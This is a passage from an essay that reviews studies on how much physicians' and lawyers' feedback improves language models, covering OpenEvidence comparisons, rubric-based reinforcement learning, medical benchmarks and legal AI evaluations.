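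The physicians' ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 74% to 77% of cases, which Feng and colleagues counted as agreement. Kappa was 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability.

Recruitment is another weakness. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians between 16 and 21 June; 214 responded, and 149 (1.2% of those emailed) completed the evaluation. The company also paid them. People who answer such an email may well be more favorable to AI tools, or to OpenEvidence, than those who ignore it. About half of the raters already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they gave it an accuracy margin of 33.8 points. Those without accounts gave it a margin of 22.6 points, so familiarity with the tool increased the overall margin but doesn't explain all of it.

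Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same comparisons. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match, from −1 for exactly reversed to 1 for identical. Averaged over the five dimensions, it was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which rated its own answers far too highly. Combining the three judges gave −0.07, no better than a random order. These figures are coarse because, with only four systems to rank, a single swapped pair lowers tau by a third. But a developer who used such judges to choose between general models would still often choose differently from the physicians.

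### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every respect:

| | NYU Langone study | Real-POCQi study |
|---|---|---|
| Source of doctors' questions | 100 from the hospital's GPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Physician raters | 12, with no known matching by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | two answers side by side |
| OpenEvidence's answers | through the website | through an API |
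| Published data | scoring guide and sample questions | all questions, answers and ratings |
| OpenEvidence's role | none | supplied questions, ran survey, paid raters |

The source of the questions can't fully explain why the studies disagree, even though each used queries from the users of a system it tested. Feng and colleagues also had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won those too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. At NYU Langone, it had trailed GPT by 25 points on questions from the same collection. Whether doctors or LLMs judged the answers doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because LLM judges in the Real-POCQi study also mostly ranked OpenEvidence first.

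The rubrics probably account for part of it. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski quotes a complaint from OpenEvidence that it scored 20% worse on one HealthBench item because it hadn't used a particular email header. That criterion makes sense for an email-writing task, but it isn't much of a test of medical knowledge. Feng and colleagues left out writing, translation and summary tasks, and kept the kind of question that OpenEvidence is designed to answer. Their physicians could also give credit for anything that seemed useful, including things a rubric would miss because its author hadn't thought of them in advance.

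The choice of questions still matters. OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy was about ten points smaller on HealthBench than on its own users' queries, although the HealthBench figure has a wide margin of error. Doctors may be sending each tool the questions it handles best. Adam Rodman, a physician who runs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, a sample of OpenEvidence queries will contain more lookups and fewer difficult cases than a sample from a hospital's GPT service.

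An October 2026 study in *JAMA* covered 271 million OpenEvidence queries. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on a French-language medical site, 33.1% of the queries were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. This is a good argument for specialist raters, because the doctor who asks a question is often poorly placed to notice that the answer is wrong.

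Both sides also have interests. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the NYU Langone team of concealing a conflict of interest. It said the team had asked for access to its API to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests as the rules required. The preprint's disclosures include his consulting for Google, which makes Gemini. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, fixed their analysis in advance and did it without knowing which system was which. These are good safeguards against a biased analysis, but not against a biased sample of questions or raters.

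The NYU Langone study is good evidence that general models can match or beat two leading clinical tools on questions that clinicians put to a general model. Feng and colleagues' study is good evidence that specialists, at least those willing to rate the answers, prefer OpenEvidence's answers to quick clinical questions. I trust the direction of each result for the kind of question it tested, but I put little weight on the size of either gap. Both studies also cover only the models available at the time. In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced three new models for clinicians and a perfect MedQA score for a model named Darwin, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

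Neither study measured what doctors did with the answers. Kucharski describes an evaluation of an AI tool that covered almost 1,500 patient encounters in Kenyan clinics. The tool's recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one.

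### Physicians helped train the general models

These comparisons are also hard to interpret because paid specialists work on general models too. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs in two years, and that their feedback had "directly informed model training". By June the count had passed 700,000, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). That is about 600 times as many judgements as Feng and colleagues collected.

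The physician and country counts match HealthBench's, so this appears to be largely the same network. If so, physicians who helped define a good answer on the test also helped teach OpenAI's models what a good answer is. GPT-5.2's lead on HealthBench may then show that expert feedback works, rather than that a general model can do without it. This overlap would also help explain why GPT came first on HealthBench but last in the Real-POCQi study, where other physicians applied their own standards.

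Much less is known about the medical tools because OpenEvidence and UpToDate have not published how their systems work. Their answers could depend more on a good search engine than on physicians' judgements. Their makers also designed them for clinicians. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician in Washington, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence partly because of its layout and references. The blinded comparisons removed most of the layout, but not the differences in what the answers included.

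A later OpenAI test gives some idea of how much the surrounding product can matter. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, covers consultations, medical writing and research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and about a third come from attempts to make the models fail. OpenAI also made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. Answers lose points for running beyond 2,000 characters, which discourages models from padding them to meet more criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the launch scores, out of 100:

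| Source of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with web access and unlimited time | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The top two rows use the same model, GPT-5.4. ChatGPT for Clinicians adds a search of medical sources and other tools for clinical work, which raised the score by almost 11 points. GPT-5.4 alone and Gemini differed by only about four points. A comparison between OpenEvidence and a general model without such tools could therefore show a large gap even if the underlying models were equally well trained. OpenAI designed both the test and the product, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers, which is reason for some caution about the exact size of the gain.

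A score of 59 also doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong. Before launch, doctors tried the product on 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its answers safe and accurate. The benchmark focuses on cases where models struggle, and its rubrics cover more than safety.

OpenAI's June report describes a further comparison, in which one group of physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Another group reviewed their answers alongside those of several models, 3,500 answers in all. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free ChatGPT users, above the physicians. They also found that it missed warning signs less often and was better at asking for missing information. The paediatrician in the fever example would want a model to learn professional habits like these, and OpenAI credits its physicians' reviews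 for part of the improvement. It has not published a version trained without those reviews, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

### A medical model and its general twin

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that the medical models it tested mostly failed to beat general ones. The paper cautions that this does not show medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. A fairer test would compare two models that differ only in their medical training.

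*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared two more closely related models, Gemma and MedGemma. Gemma is a general model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and MedGemma is a version of it with further medical training. The models wrote conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of earlier ones. They were given either the title of the meta-analysis alone or the title with the abstracts of all the studies it included. Three LLM judges scored each conclusion from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the published one.

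| | Title only | Title and all source abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| MedGemma | 2.17 | 2.72 |
| MedGemma's lead | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Medical training helped when the models had only the title. Once they also had the source documents, MedGemma's lead over Gemma shrank by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.054). The documents improved Gemma's score by 0.81 points, twice as much as medical training had. Gemini Flash 2.5, a stronger general model, scored 2.90 from the title alone, higher than MedGemma scored with every abstract.

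Ha and colleagues conclude that good retrieval is more worthwhile than medical fine-tuning, but their other results complicate this. In a more realistic test, the models had to search 25,000 abstracts, most of them irrelevant, and received the five best matches for each query. MedGemma led by 0.31 points, nearly as much as with no documents. With ten matches per query, it led by 0.15. Medical training may still help when a search returns an incomplete or muddled set of papers, as doctors' searches often do.

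Nine people with backgrounds in pharmacy, biology or health science, none of them physicians, checked a sample of 20 meta-analyses. Their scores followed the same pattern as the LLM judges', but the sample was too small to establish a difference between Gemma and MedGemma in either condition. The experiment also measures the effect of MedGemma's medical training as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of experts' preferences.

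The documents could substitute mostly for factual knowledge, as did the reference answers that improved LLM judges on legal questions. They didn't give the models the judgement to tell when a source was wrong. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, all seven models tested presented the false findings as coherent conclusions. Their scores fell to between 0.98 and 1.19, lower than without any abstracts, and MedGemma, at 1.00, did no better than the rest.

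## How few expert judgements are enough?

Researchers can isolate what physicians' feedback adds by training the same model several times and changing only the expert input. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ClinAlign* with help from 111 physicians, at a reported cost of about $15,000. Most of the team works at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

### From 7,034 questions to 119 principles

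Lyu and colleagues started with 103,575 questions from public collections of preference data, mostly from ordinary chatbot users. GPT-5.1 picked out the 7,034 medical ones. Each came with two answers and a label showing which one people had preferred. Three physicians then judged each pair again, and the majority decided which answer counted as better.

Next, GPT-5.1 used each question, both answers and the physicians' choice to draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician flagged criteria that were wrong, vague or missing, and another checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. Three quarters of the rubrics needed one round, and none needed more than three.

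To avoid correcting a rubric for every new question, the team looked for patterns in the rubrics already corrected. They sorted the criteria by the urgency of the question, the kind of uncertainty, whether the person asking was a professional, and which of 21 task types applied. Software grouped similar criteria within each category, GPT-5.1 summarized each group in a sentence, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles.

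The question about a two-year-old's fever would probably count as "conditionally emergent", since nobody can rule out a serious illness without more details. Under one principle for such questions, the answer should use calm language, give next steps in order, and state clearly when and where to seek care in person. For a new question, GPT-5.1 chooses the categories, looks up the matching principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric. The team produced rubrics for another 16,872 questions this way, without physician review.

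### What the corrections added

Lyu and colleagues used the rubrics to train with reinforcement learning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a larger open model scored them against the rubric. The last two columns below come from another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench, full | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
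|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.2 | 40.6 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 80.7 |
| Principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 44.7 | 87.2 |

On HealthBench Hard, the draft rubrics alone raised the score by 16.0 points, and the physicians' corrections added 1.7. The corrections mattered more on the full test, where the drafts added 6.3 points and the corrections another 4.1. On reasoning, the drafts produced no gain, while the corrected rubrics produced a gain of 6.9 points. But the corrections lowered the safety score by 3.6 points, although Lyu and colleagues credit physicians with making safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Perhaps the physicians removed warnings that they thought excessive but that the safety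 test rewards. Chance may also explain some of these differences. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error and say that the gains in reasoning are not consistently significant.

More questions helped at least as much as better rubrics. In a separate experiment, the team kept the amount of computation fixed and used from 1,000 to 20,000 different questions, repeating the smaller sets more often. Scores rose at every step, most steeply between 1,000 and 5,000. If that holds elsewhere, a physician may do more good by spending an hour on a new kind of case than by polishing the rubric for a familiar one.

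The largest gains were on creative writing prompts, where the model's score went from 13.2 to 50.5 after training on the drafts and to 55.3 after training on the corrected rubrics. Medical criteria don't teach storytelling, so the model must have learned something more general, such as doing what the user asked and organizing the answer. An LLM judge scored this test, and such judges tend to like longer answers, so length may explain part of the gain. The result supports the view that much of good judgement is shared between fields. It also means that a model whose medical score rises after medical training has not necessarily become more skilled at medicine.

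The table shows how much correcting a rubric helps, but not how much the 21,102 individual judgements behind the drafts contributed. Even GPT-5.1's drafts relied on physicians, because GPT-5.1 had access to the answer the majority had preferred. Lyu and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics drafted from the users' original choices, or from no choices.

### How far physicians differ from users

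All three physicians preferred the same answer in 55.2% of cases, and in the other 44.8% they split two to one. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three possible pairs of physicians agrees. The average agreement between two physicians is therefore

0.552 + 0.448 × 1/3 = 0.70

or about 70%. The reported kappa is 0.47. A straight choice between two answers would give about 0.40 at that level of agreement, so the physicians could probably also call a tie.

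Physicians matched the users' original choices 60 to 64% of the time, so a layperson's preference predicts a physician's only 6 to 10 percentage points less well than another physician's does. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gap to a systematic difference between clinical and lay preferences, but careless voting could also produce it, because users who sometimes choose at random will match everyone less often. The questions were everyday ones put to chatbots, and in many pairs both answers may have been medically acceptable. The gap could be much wider for pairs in which one answer contains a dangerous mistake.

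### Less than a minute per pass

The physicians' work took 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, which comes to $15,172.80. Per question that is 5.4 minutes and $2.16.

An average of 5.4 minutes per question is very fast. Each question needed at least five passes: three judgements, a review of the rubric and an audit of the review. With repeated rounds, the average was about 5.7 passes, which leaves about 57 seconds for each. The physicians whom OpenEvidence recruited took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers. At that pace, the three judgements alone would have taken more than six minutes.

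A physician can read two short answers and pick the better one in a minute, but checking 20 criteria against a guideline takes longer. Either the 632 hours leave out some of the work, or many of the reviews were cursory. If they were cursory, the extra 1.7 points on HealthBench Hard reflect the benefit of a quick look by a physician, and careful revision might have added more.

### Expertise that arrives through a reference answer

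One of Gunjal and colleagues' training examples illustrates why their model-written rubrics worked better when the model had a reference answer. A 65 kg man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky, and the rubric lists that dose as an essential criterion.

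The formula is in textbooks, but stopping at about a fifth of the calculated amount is a professional threshold, the kind of knowledge that seemed least likely to carry over from general tuning. The threshold got into training through one sentence in a reference answer, which the model that wrote the rubric only had to copy. If the reference answer had been wrong, the training would have rewarded the mistake. The reference answers in this larger training set came from existing collections, so language models may have written some of the supposedly expert ones.

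The model that writes the rubrics matters too. When the models had no reference answers to work from, rubrics written by the small model o3-mini led to a HealthBench score of 32.4%, and rubrics written by GPT-4o led to 34.2%. Physicians' rubrics led to 34.8%, though with a slightly smaller training set. By 2025, a stronger model had closed most of the gap with physicians on this measure.

### A medical model trained without physicians' ratings

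Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*, used no physicians' ratings in training at all. They assembled 20,000 tasks. Half were multiple-choice exam questions with an answer key. For the other half, GPT-5 Chat read published case reports and turned each into a question with a rubric of up to eight criteria. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been through pretraining, and also tried each half separately:

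| Training signal | HealthBench | Medbullets (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Answer keys only | 24.2 | 64.5 |
| Rubrics only | 63.7 | 44.8 |
| Both | 65.4 | 64.0 |

Answer keys more than doubled the exam score but hardly changed the quality of the model's conversations. Rubrics improved the conversations most but had a smaller effect on exam scores. A developer who has only answer keys can therefore produce a model that recalls a field's facts but still answers users' questions badly.

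In training, the model wrote eight answers to each question, and the team added a ready-made "teacher" answer from a stronger model only if it scored higher than all eight. As the model improved, the teacher answers dropped out. When the team kept them in throughout, the HealthBench score fell from 65.4 to 52.7, close to the teacher's own 51.9. Example answers by physicians might likewise help at first but later limit how much the model improves.

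Examples are still essential for teaching facts a model hasn't been trained on. Chen and colleagues invented a drug, AHA-Medicine, and named it only in the teacher answers. A model trained purely on scores never produced the name. Mixing teacher answers into the usual kind of reinforcement learning didn't work either, because that method adjusts the model in proportion to the probability it already gives each word or piece of a word. For the invented name, that probability was about 1 in 1,000. After the team corrected for this effect, it reached 99% within eight training steps. Similarly, a model won't discover a hospital's unwritten rule from scores alone, so someone who knows the rule has to write it down.

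Chen and colleagues then used more data and larger models. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 70.1 on HealthBench, compared with 57.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 62.5. But on MedXpertQA, a set of very hard exam questions, it scored 48.1, compared with 64.4 for GPT-6 Astra. The smaller model has become better than GPT-6 Astra at writing what medical rubrics reward, although it has less medical knowledge. The instructions to GPT-5 Chat helped it with the format, because they included a sample conversation with scored criteria much like HealthBench's.

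People checked only small samples of the data. A senior medical student looked at 130 rubrics and rejected four. A doctor graded 200 individual decisions, and the model that scored answers during training agreed with the doctor's grades at a kappa of 0.62.

The team ran a similar experiment in law, using 10,000 multiple-choice questions and an answer key, without lawyers. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 18.6 to 51.9 on LexEval and from 41.8 to 67.4 on LawBench, two tests of legal knowledge and tasks, which is a large gain for so little expert labour. But in medicine, answer keys alone barely improved open-ended answers. No lawyer read the legal model's work either, so it's unclear whether a client would get better advice from it.

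### What model-written criteria leave out

Criteria written by models tend to miss unusual cases. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics for HealthBench with the physicians' originals. The models' rubrics covered the general intent but not the fine clinical detail. They were closest to the physicians' versions when the models were shown human rubrics for similar questions, which is another way to reuse experts' earlier work.

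In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated criteria for programs that carry out tasks on websites and with software tools. Model-written criteria scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5, and expert-written ones scored 4.4 to 4.6. The experts thought of obstacles that the model sometimes overlooked, such as a site blocking a program that sends too many requests in a row. An average rating makes this kind of gap look small. In medicine, a criterion that matters in one case out of 200 would barely move the average, even though it might prevent a death. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all the model-written warnings about pitfalls made no difference to their trained model's score. They suspect that anticipating dangerous mistakes takes human experience.

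Models also tend to write criteria that reward completeness. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes an attempt to have a model write rubrics for sections of research papers. The first rubrics scored a model's text higher than the experts' text, because they listed every claim, method and result and penalized the experts for what they had deliberately left out. The researchers repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics and tested each version against the expert text. By the fourth round, the rubrics scored the experts' text higher. This took no new expert labour, only examples of finished expert work.

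Medical rubrics may have the same bias even when physicians write them. For *ClinConsensus*, 141 physicians built 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria. When other physicians answered a sample of the cases, their answers met 34% of the criteria. Eleven leading models met between 40% and 52%, according to an LLM judge. These scores partly measure thoroughness, which a model can learn with little expert help. Studies that rely on such tests will therefore tend to find that a few expert judgements are enough.

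Automatic rubrics are still improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model write several rubrics for each question, keep the one that best separates good answers from bad, then add missing criteria and cut shallow ones. Across five tests, the scores matched those from expert rubrics 9% better than the best rival automatic method. Training on these rubrics also improved a model's HealthBench performance by 4.5% over the strongest alternative. The team works for Handshake AI, which supplies experts to AI developers and so has little commercial reason to exaggerate how well models can do without experts.

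### Why a hundred labels can go a long way

Part of the answer lies in the arithmetic of GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that Lyu and colleagues also used. If r is the score of one answer in a group, its effect on training depends on

(r − average score of the group) / (spread of scores in the group)

A model can't learn anything from a group of answers that all get the same score. If each of eight answers independently has a chance p of passing a pass-or-fail check, the chance that all eight pass or all eight fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 43% for a hard question with p = 0.1 and less than 1% for a question with p = 0.5.

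A rubric reduces the waste by giving partial credit, which separates a near miss from a hopeless answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Vanguard, an American investment company, with a model that rewrites users' questions so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four criteria for an LLM judge. With these criteria and an automatic measure of search quality, 44% of the groups contained different scores, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward. The right document then appeared among the first three results up to 6% more often.

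That is a good result from 100 judgements, but the task needed little financial expertise. The four criteria were whether the rewrite keeps the meaning, keeps names and numbers, is specific and is well formed. The test questions were general knowledge. The automatic measure also contributed to the gain, so the expert judgements account for only part of it.

Experts can also help by choosing questions of the right difficulty. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that about 1,000 expert-curated examples raised a model's score by 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, an independent test of following complicated instructions. The experts wrote each question, saw how leading models did on it and adjusted it until it was neither too easy nor too hard, which in the formula above means moving p toward the middle. *Autorubric* (2026) used only about 320 training prompts, taken from AdvancedIF itself,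 and $12 worth of automated judging. The model's rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this somewhat overstates the gain because the researchers picked the best of ten versions on the same prompts they used to report the result. Both studies concern careful instruction-following, which many educated people could judge, so they don't show how many labels a profession needs.

In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt an LLM judge to new material with 200 to 500 labelled comparisons. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on written debates in which several models discuss two answers and reach the verdict a person had given. Five minutes of further training on the new labels then improved its accuracy by 1.1 to 3.5 points on four tests. Labels beyond the first 500 added little.

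The four "domains" in this study are general tests for LLM judges rather than professions, and some of the labels came from answer keys, with a model supplying the wrong answers. A more serious problem for anyone copying the method in a specialized field is that Qian and colleagues kept only the examples on which the debating models reached the same verdict as the label. This filters out mistakes in the labels, but it also throws away every case in which a person saw something the models missed, and those are the cases where an expert would have the most to teach.

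Companies have reported larger gains on narrower tasks. In 2025, OpenAI let customers apply reinforcement learning to its o4-mini model using their own questions and grading rules. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* lists some early results. Accordance improved accuracy in tax analysis by 39%. Ambience's model was 12 points more accurate than physicians at assigning diagnosis codes, measured against a panel's agreed answers. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, improved the extraction of legal citations by 20%. OpenAI chose these customers to advertise the service, so they are unlikely to be typical. Their tasks also have answers that a program can largely check, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends precise, graded measures of correctness for this kind of work.

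How many labels are enough depends on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, found that the number varied widely across 30 specialized tasks and was hard to know in advance. They estimate it from a small labelled sample, using the examples the model is unsure about. If learning from one of these examples would change the model in much the same direction as learning from another, the model should need fewer labels. Their predictions were off by 8.6% on average and typically saved hundreds of labels per task, which could matter a lot when each label takes a specialist's time.

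### Experts whose work was already in the materials

The medical studies used few new expert judgements, but all of them drew on older ones:

| Study | New expert work | Earlier expert work |
|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 632 hours from 111 physicians | any physician feedback in GPT-5.1's training |
| Gunjal and colleagues | none for the HealthBench experiment | HealthBench's physician-written rubrics and reference answers |
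| Chen and colleagues | checks of 130 rubrics and 200 grading decisions | case reports, exam answer keys, any physician feedback in GPT-5 Chat's training |

GPT-5.1, the most important case, came out during the two years in which OpenAI's physicians reviewed over 600,000 model outputs. If a substantial share of that feedback went into GPT-5.1, its "AI-drafted" rubrics were partly the work of physicians OpenAI had already paid, and Lyu and colleagues' 21,102 judgements were a small addition, equal to 3.5% of OpenAI's total.

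By the best current estimate, physicians who correct a good model's rubrics therefore add about 2 points on HealthBench Hard and 4 on the full test, and possibly more for reasoning. This is the value of only the last few hours of expert work, which came after many thousands of others. Nobody seems to have measured the value of all of it, which would require repeating the experiment with a rubric writer that had never received physicians' feedback and with the users' preferences in place of the physicians'.

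Medicine also has an unusual number of published case reports, exams and guidelines. A freight company's dispatchers leave much less for a model to learn from, and a law firm's best work is usually confidential. The first hundred judgements in such a field could be far more useful than the last hundred in medicine. The bicarbonate example and the invented drug suggest asking experts first to write out the thresholds and local facts that no public document contains, and then to label as many different situations as possible, especially those where they disagree with the model.

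## What does legal work need from lawyers' feedback?

Legislatures and courts publish large amounts of law, and many legal exams come with answer keys, so a model can learn a good deal of law without a lawyer's help. Much of what clients pay for is harder to find in public, including judgments about which risks matter to a particular client, what to ask the other side for and when to give way.

### A reassuring answer about a contract

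Suppose a small clinic pays £2,000 a month for software that stores its patients' records. The draft contract limits the supplier's total liability to the fees the clinic paid in the 12 months before a claim. The clinic's manager asks a model whether this clause is normal and whether she can sign.

One answer tells her that she can sign with confidence because the clause is standard, courts usually enforce such limits between businesses, and the clinic can still recover up to £24,000. Another advises her to wait. If the supplier leaks the records after three months, the clinic can recover only the £6,000 it will have paid by then, while informing patients and settling their claims might cost £200,000. This answer also suggests a separate, higher limit for data breaches and asks which country's law governs the contract, because the rules on such limits vary.

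A layperson could easily prefer the first answer, which is friendly and definite, but a lawyer would reject it. Although most of its statements are true, it leaves the client exposed to the loss she should worry about most.

There is some evidence that laypeople prefer legal advice that sounds confident. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers' advice. The paper notes that lawyers often hedge and set out both sides of an argument. This doesn't mean the model's advice was worse. But if people without legal training choose between answers by how confident they sound, preference tuning will teach a model to sound confident.

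### What a program can check

A program could verify several things about the reassuring answer, and the answer would pass:

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a cited case exist? | a search of a case database |
| Does a quotation match its source? | a comparison of the two texts |
| Is an exam answer or a sum correct? | an answer key or a calculator |
| Does the case support the point? | a lawyer, or an LLM judge that has the case |
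| Does the right country's law apply? | a lawyer, once the facts are clear |
| Is the limit too low for this client? | a lawyer who knows the client's risks |
| Should the client insist on a higher one? | a lawyer who knows how badly each side wants the deal |

The hard part is knowing that a rubric should include "warns that the limit is much lower in the first year." Once a lawyer has added that item, an LLM judge can check for the warning.

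Turning such criteria into ordinary computer code works less well. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models rewrite general criteria as scoring programs, then tested whether the programs picked the better of two texts. The best program was right 91% of the time about the quality of arguments but only 53% of the time about medical answers in HealthBench, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 was right about 64% of the HealthBench answers without any criteria. *ExecRubrics* did not test legal answers, but law probably resembles medicine here, since a wrong answer can be as well argued as a right one.

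Style is surprisingly easy to measure. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a legal answer into style, elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning. Their style program compares a text with 1,000 Chinese court judgments on features such as legal vocabulary, emotive words and sentence length. It picked the authentic text over a model's imitation 79% of the time. However, advice to a clinic manager needs a different tone from a Chinese court judgment.

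Cai and colleagues used an LLM judge for the elements and tested whether this kind of feedback works better than an answer key. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate example answers, and it averaged 60.6% on five tasks, including predicting criminal charges and calculating sums of money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers brought the average to 60.9%. A reward model trained on the judge's scores raised it to 66.7%. The test counted only final answers, so rewarding the elements improved those answers more than rewarding them directly did. On the chain of reasoning, the gain was only 0.4 points. The experts supplied the framework and criteria, and software and models did the scoring.

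### Invented cases

A program can check for the best-known failure of legal AI, which is inventing citations. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), a report from a company that tests AI systems, put the number of reported court submissions with invented citations or faulty AI analysis at over 370 worldwide. A speech published by the Singapore Courts describes similar incidents in Singapore, India, Canada and the United Kingdom. In 2024, researchers at Stanford found that even commercial research tools built on legal databases sometimes misstated the law or cited sources that did not support their claims.

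Software can catch an invented case by looking it up. A real case that doesn't establish the point it's cited for is more dangerous because it passes that check, and someone has to read it to find the error.

### PRBench

The largest public collection of lawyers' criteria is in *PRBench*, a test from Scale AI that covers law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for it. Those who worked on the legal part all held an American law degree or a foreign equivalent. They wrote 500 tasks based on questions that they or their clients would actually ask, and 9,092 criteria for grading the answers. Each criterion either adds or subtracts up to 10 points. One category of questions concerns how a contract divides risk, including whether to negotiate a higher liability cap.

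A second expert reviewed and edited each task. After collection, an independent expert accepted 93.9% of the criteria across both fields. But accepting a sensible criterion is easier than thinking of one, and the check doesn't show how similar two lawyers' lists would have been if they had worked separately. Two experts also graded the same answers to 101 tasks, marking which criteria each answer met. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59, and the chosen LLM judge, o4-mini, agreed with them about as well, at 0.60. So experts differ fairly often about whether an answer meets the criteria, even when the criteria are written down.

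In November 2025, the best model scored 0.50 on the legal tasks and 0.37 on the 250 hardest. Akyürek and colleagues chose the hard set from the tasks the models did worst on, so a low score there was guaranteed. They give no score for lawyers under the same conditions. Physicians who answered ClinConsensus cases met 34% of the criteria, so a model at 0.37 may not be far below a practising lawyer.

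Web search did little to improve scores on the hard legal tasks. It raised o3's score from 0.352 to 0.398, but GPT-5's rose by less than 0.01 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 0.297 to 0.255. The models that got worse tended to rely on what they had found instead of giving a coherent answer. The tasks were designed to be solvable without searching, so they test judgement more than access to the law.

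Scores for newer models are scarce. The public ranking of the hard set stops at GPT-5, according to the legal software company Harvey. When Harvey ran the test itself in 2026, the open model Kimi K3 met 36.0% of the criteria, about the same as GPT-5 a year earlier. Models do far better on questions with fixed answers. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) page in October 2026, with 88.56%.

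### Legal products, ChatGPT and lawyers

In February 2025, Vals AI published its first comparison of legal AI products with lawyers, covering seven tasks such as summarizing documents and marking up contracts. The lawyers came from Cognia Law, a legal services company, and Harvey did best among the products, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025) reports that AI beat the lawyers on four of the seven tasks. The test included no general chatbot, so it couldn't show whether the products' legal specialization mattered.

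In an October 2025 study, Vals AI gave 200 questions about American law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers from an American firm. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms had supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and suitability for sending to a colleague or client for 10%.

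All four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. Their main advantage was a better collection of legal sources, and they scored six points higher than ChatGPT on sources on average. ChatGPT did better on questions that needed the latest guidance because it had access to the open web.

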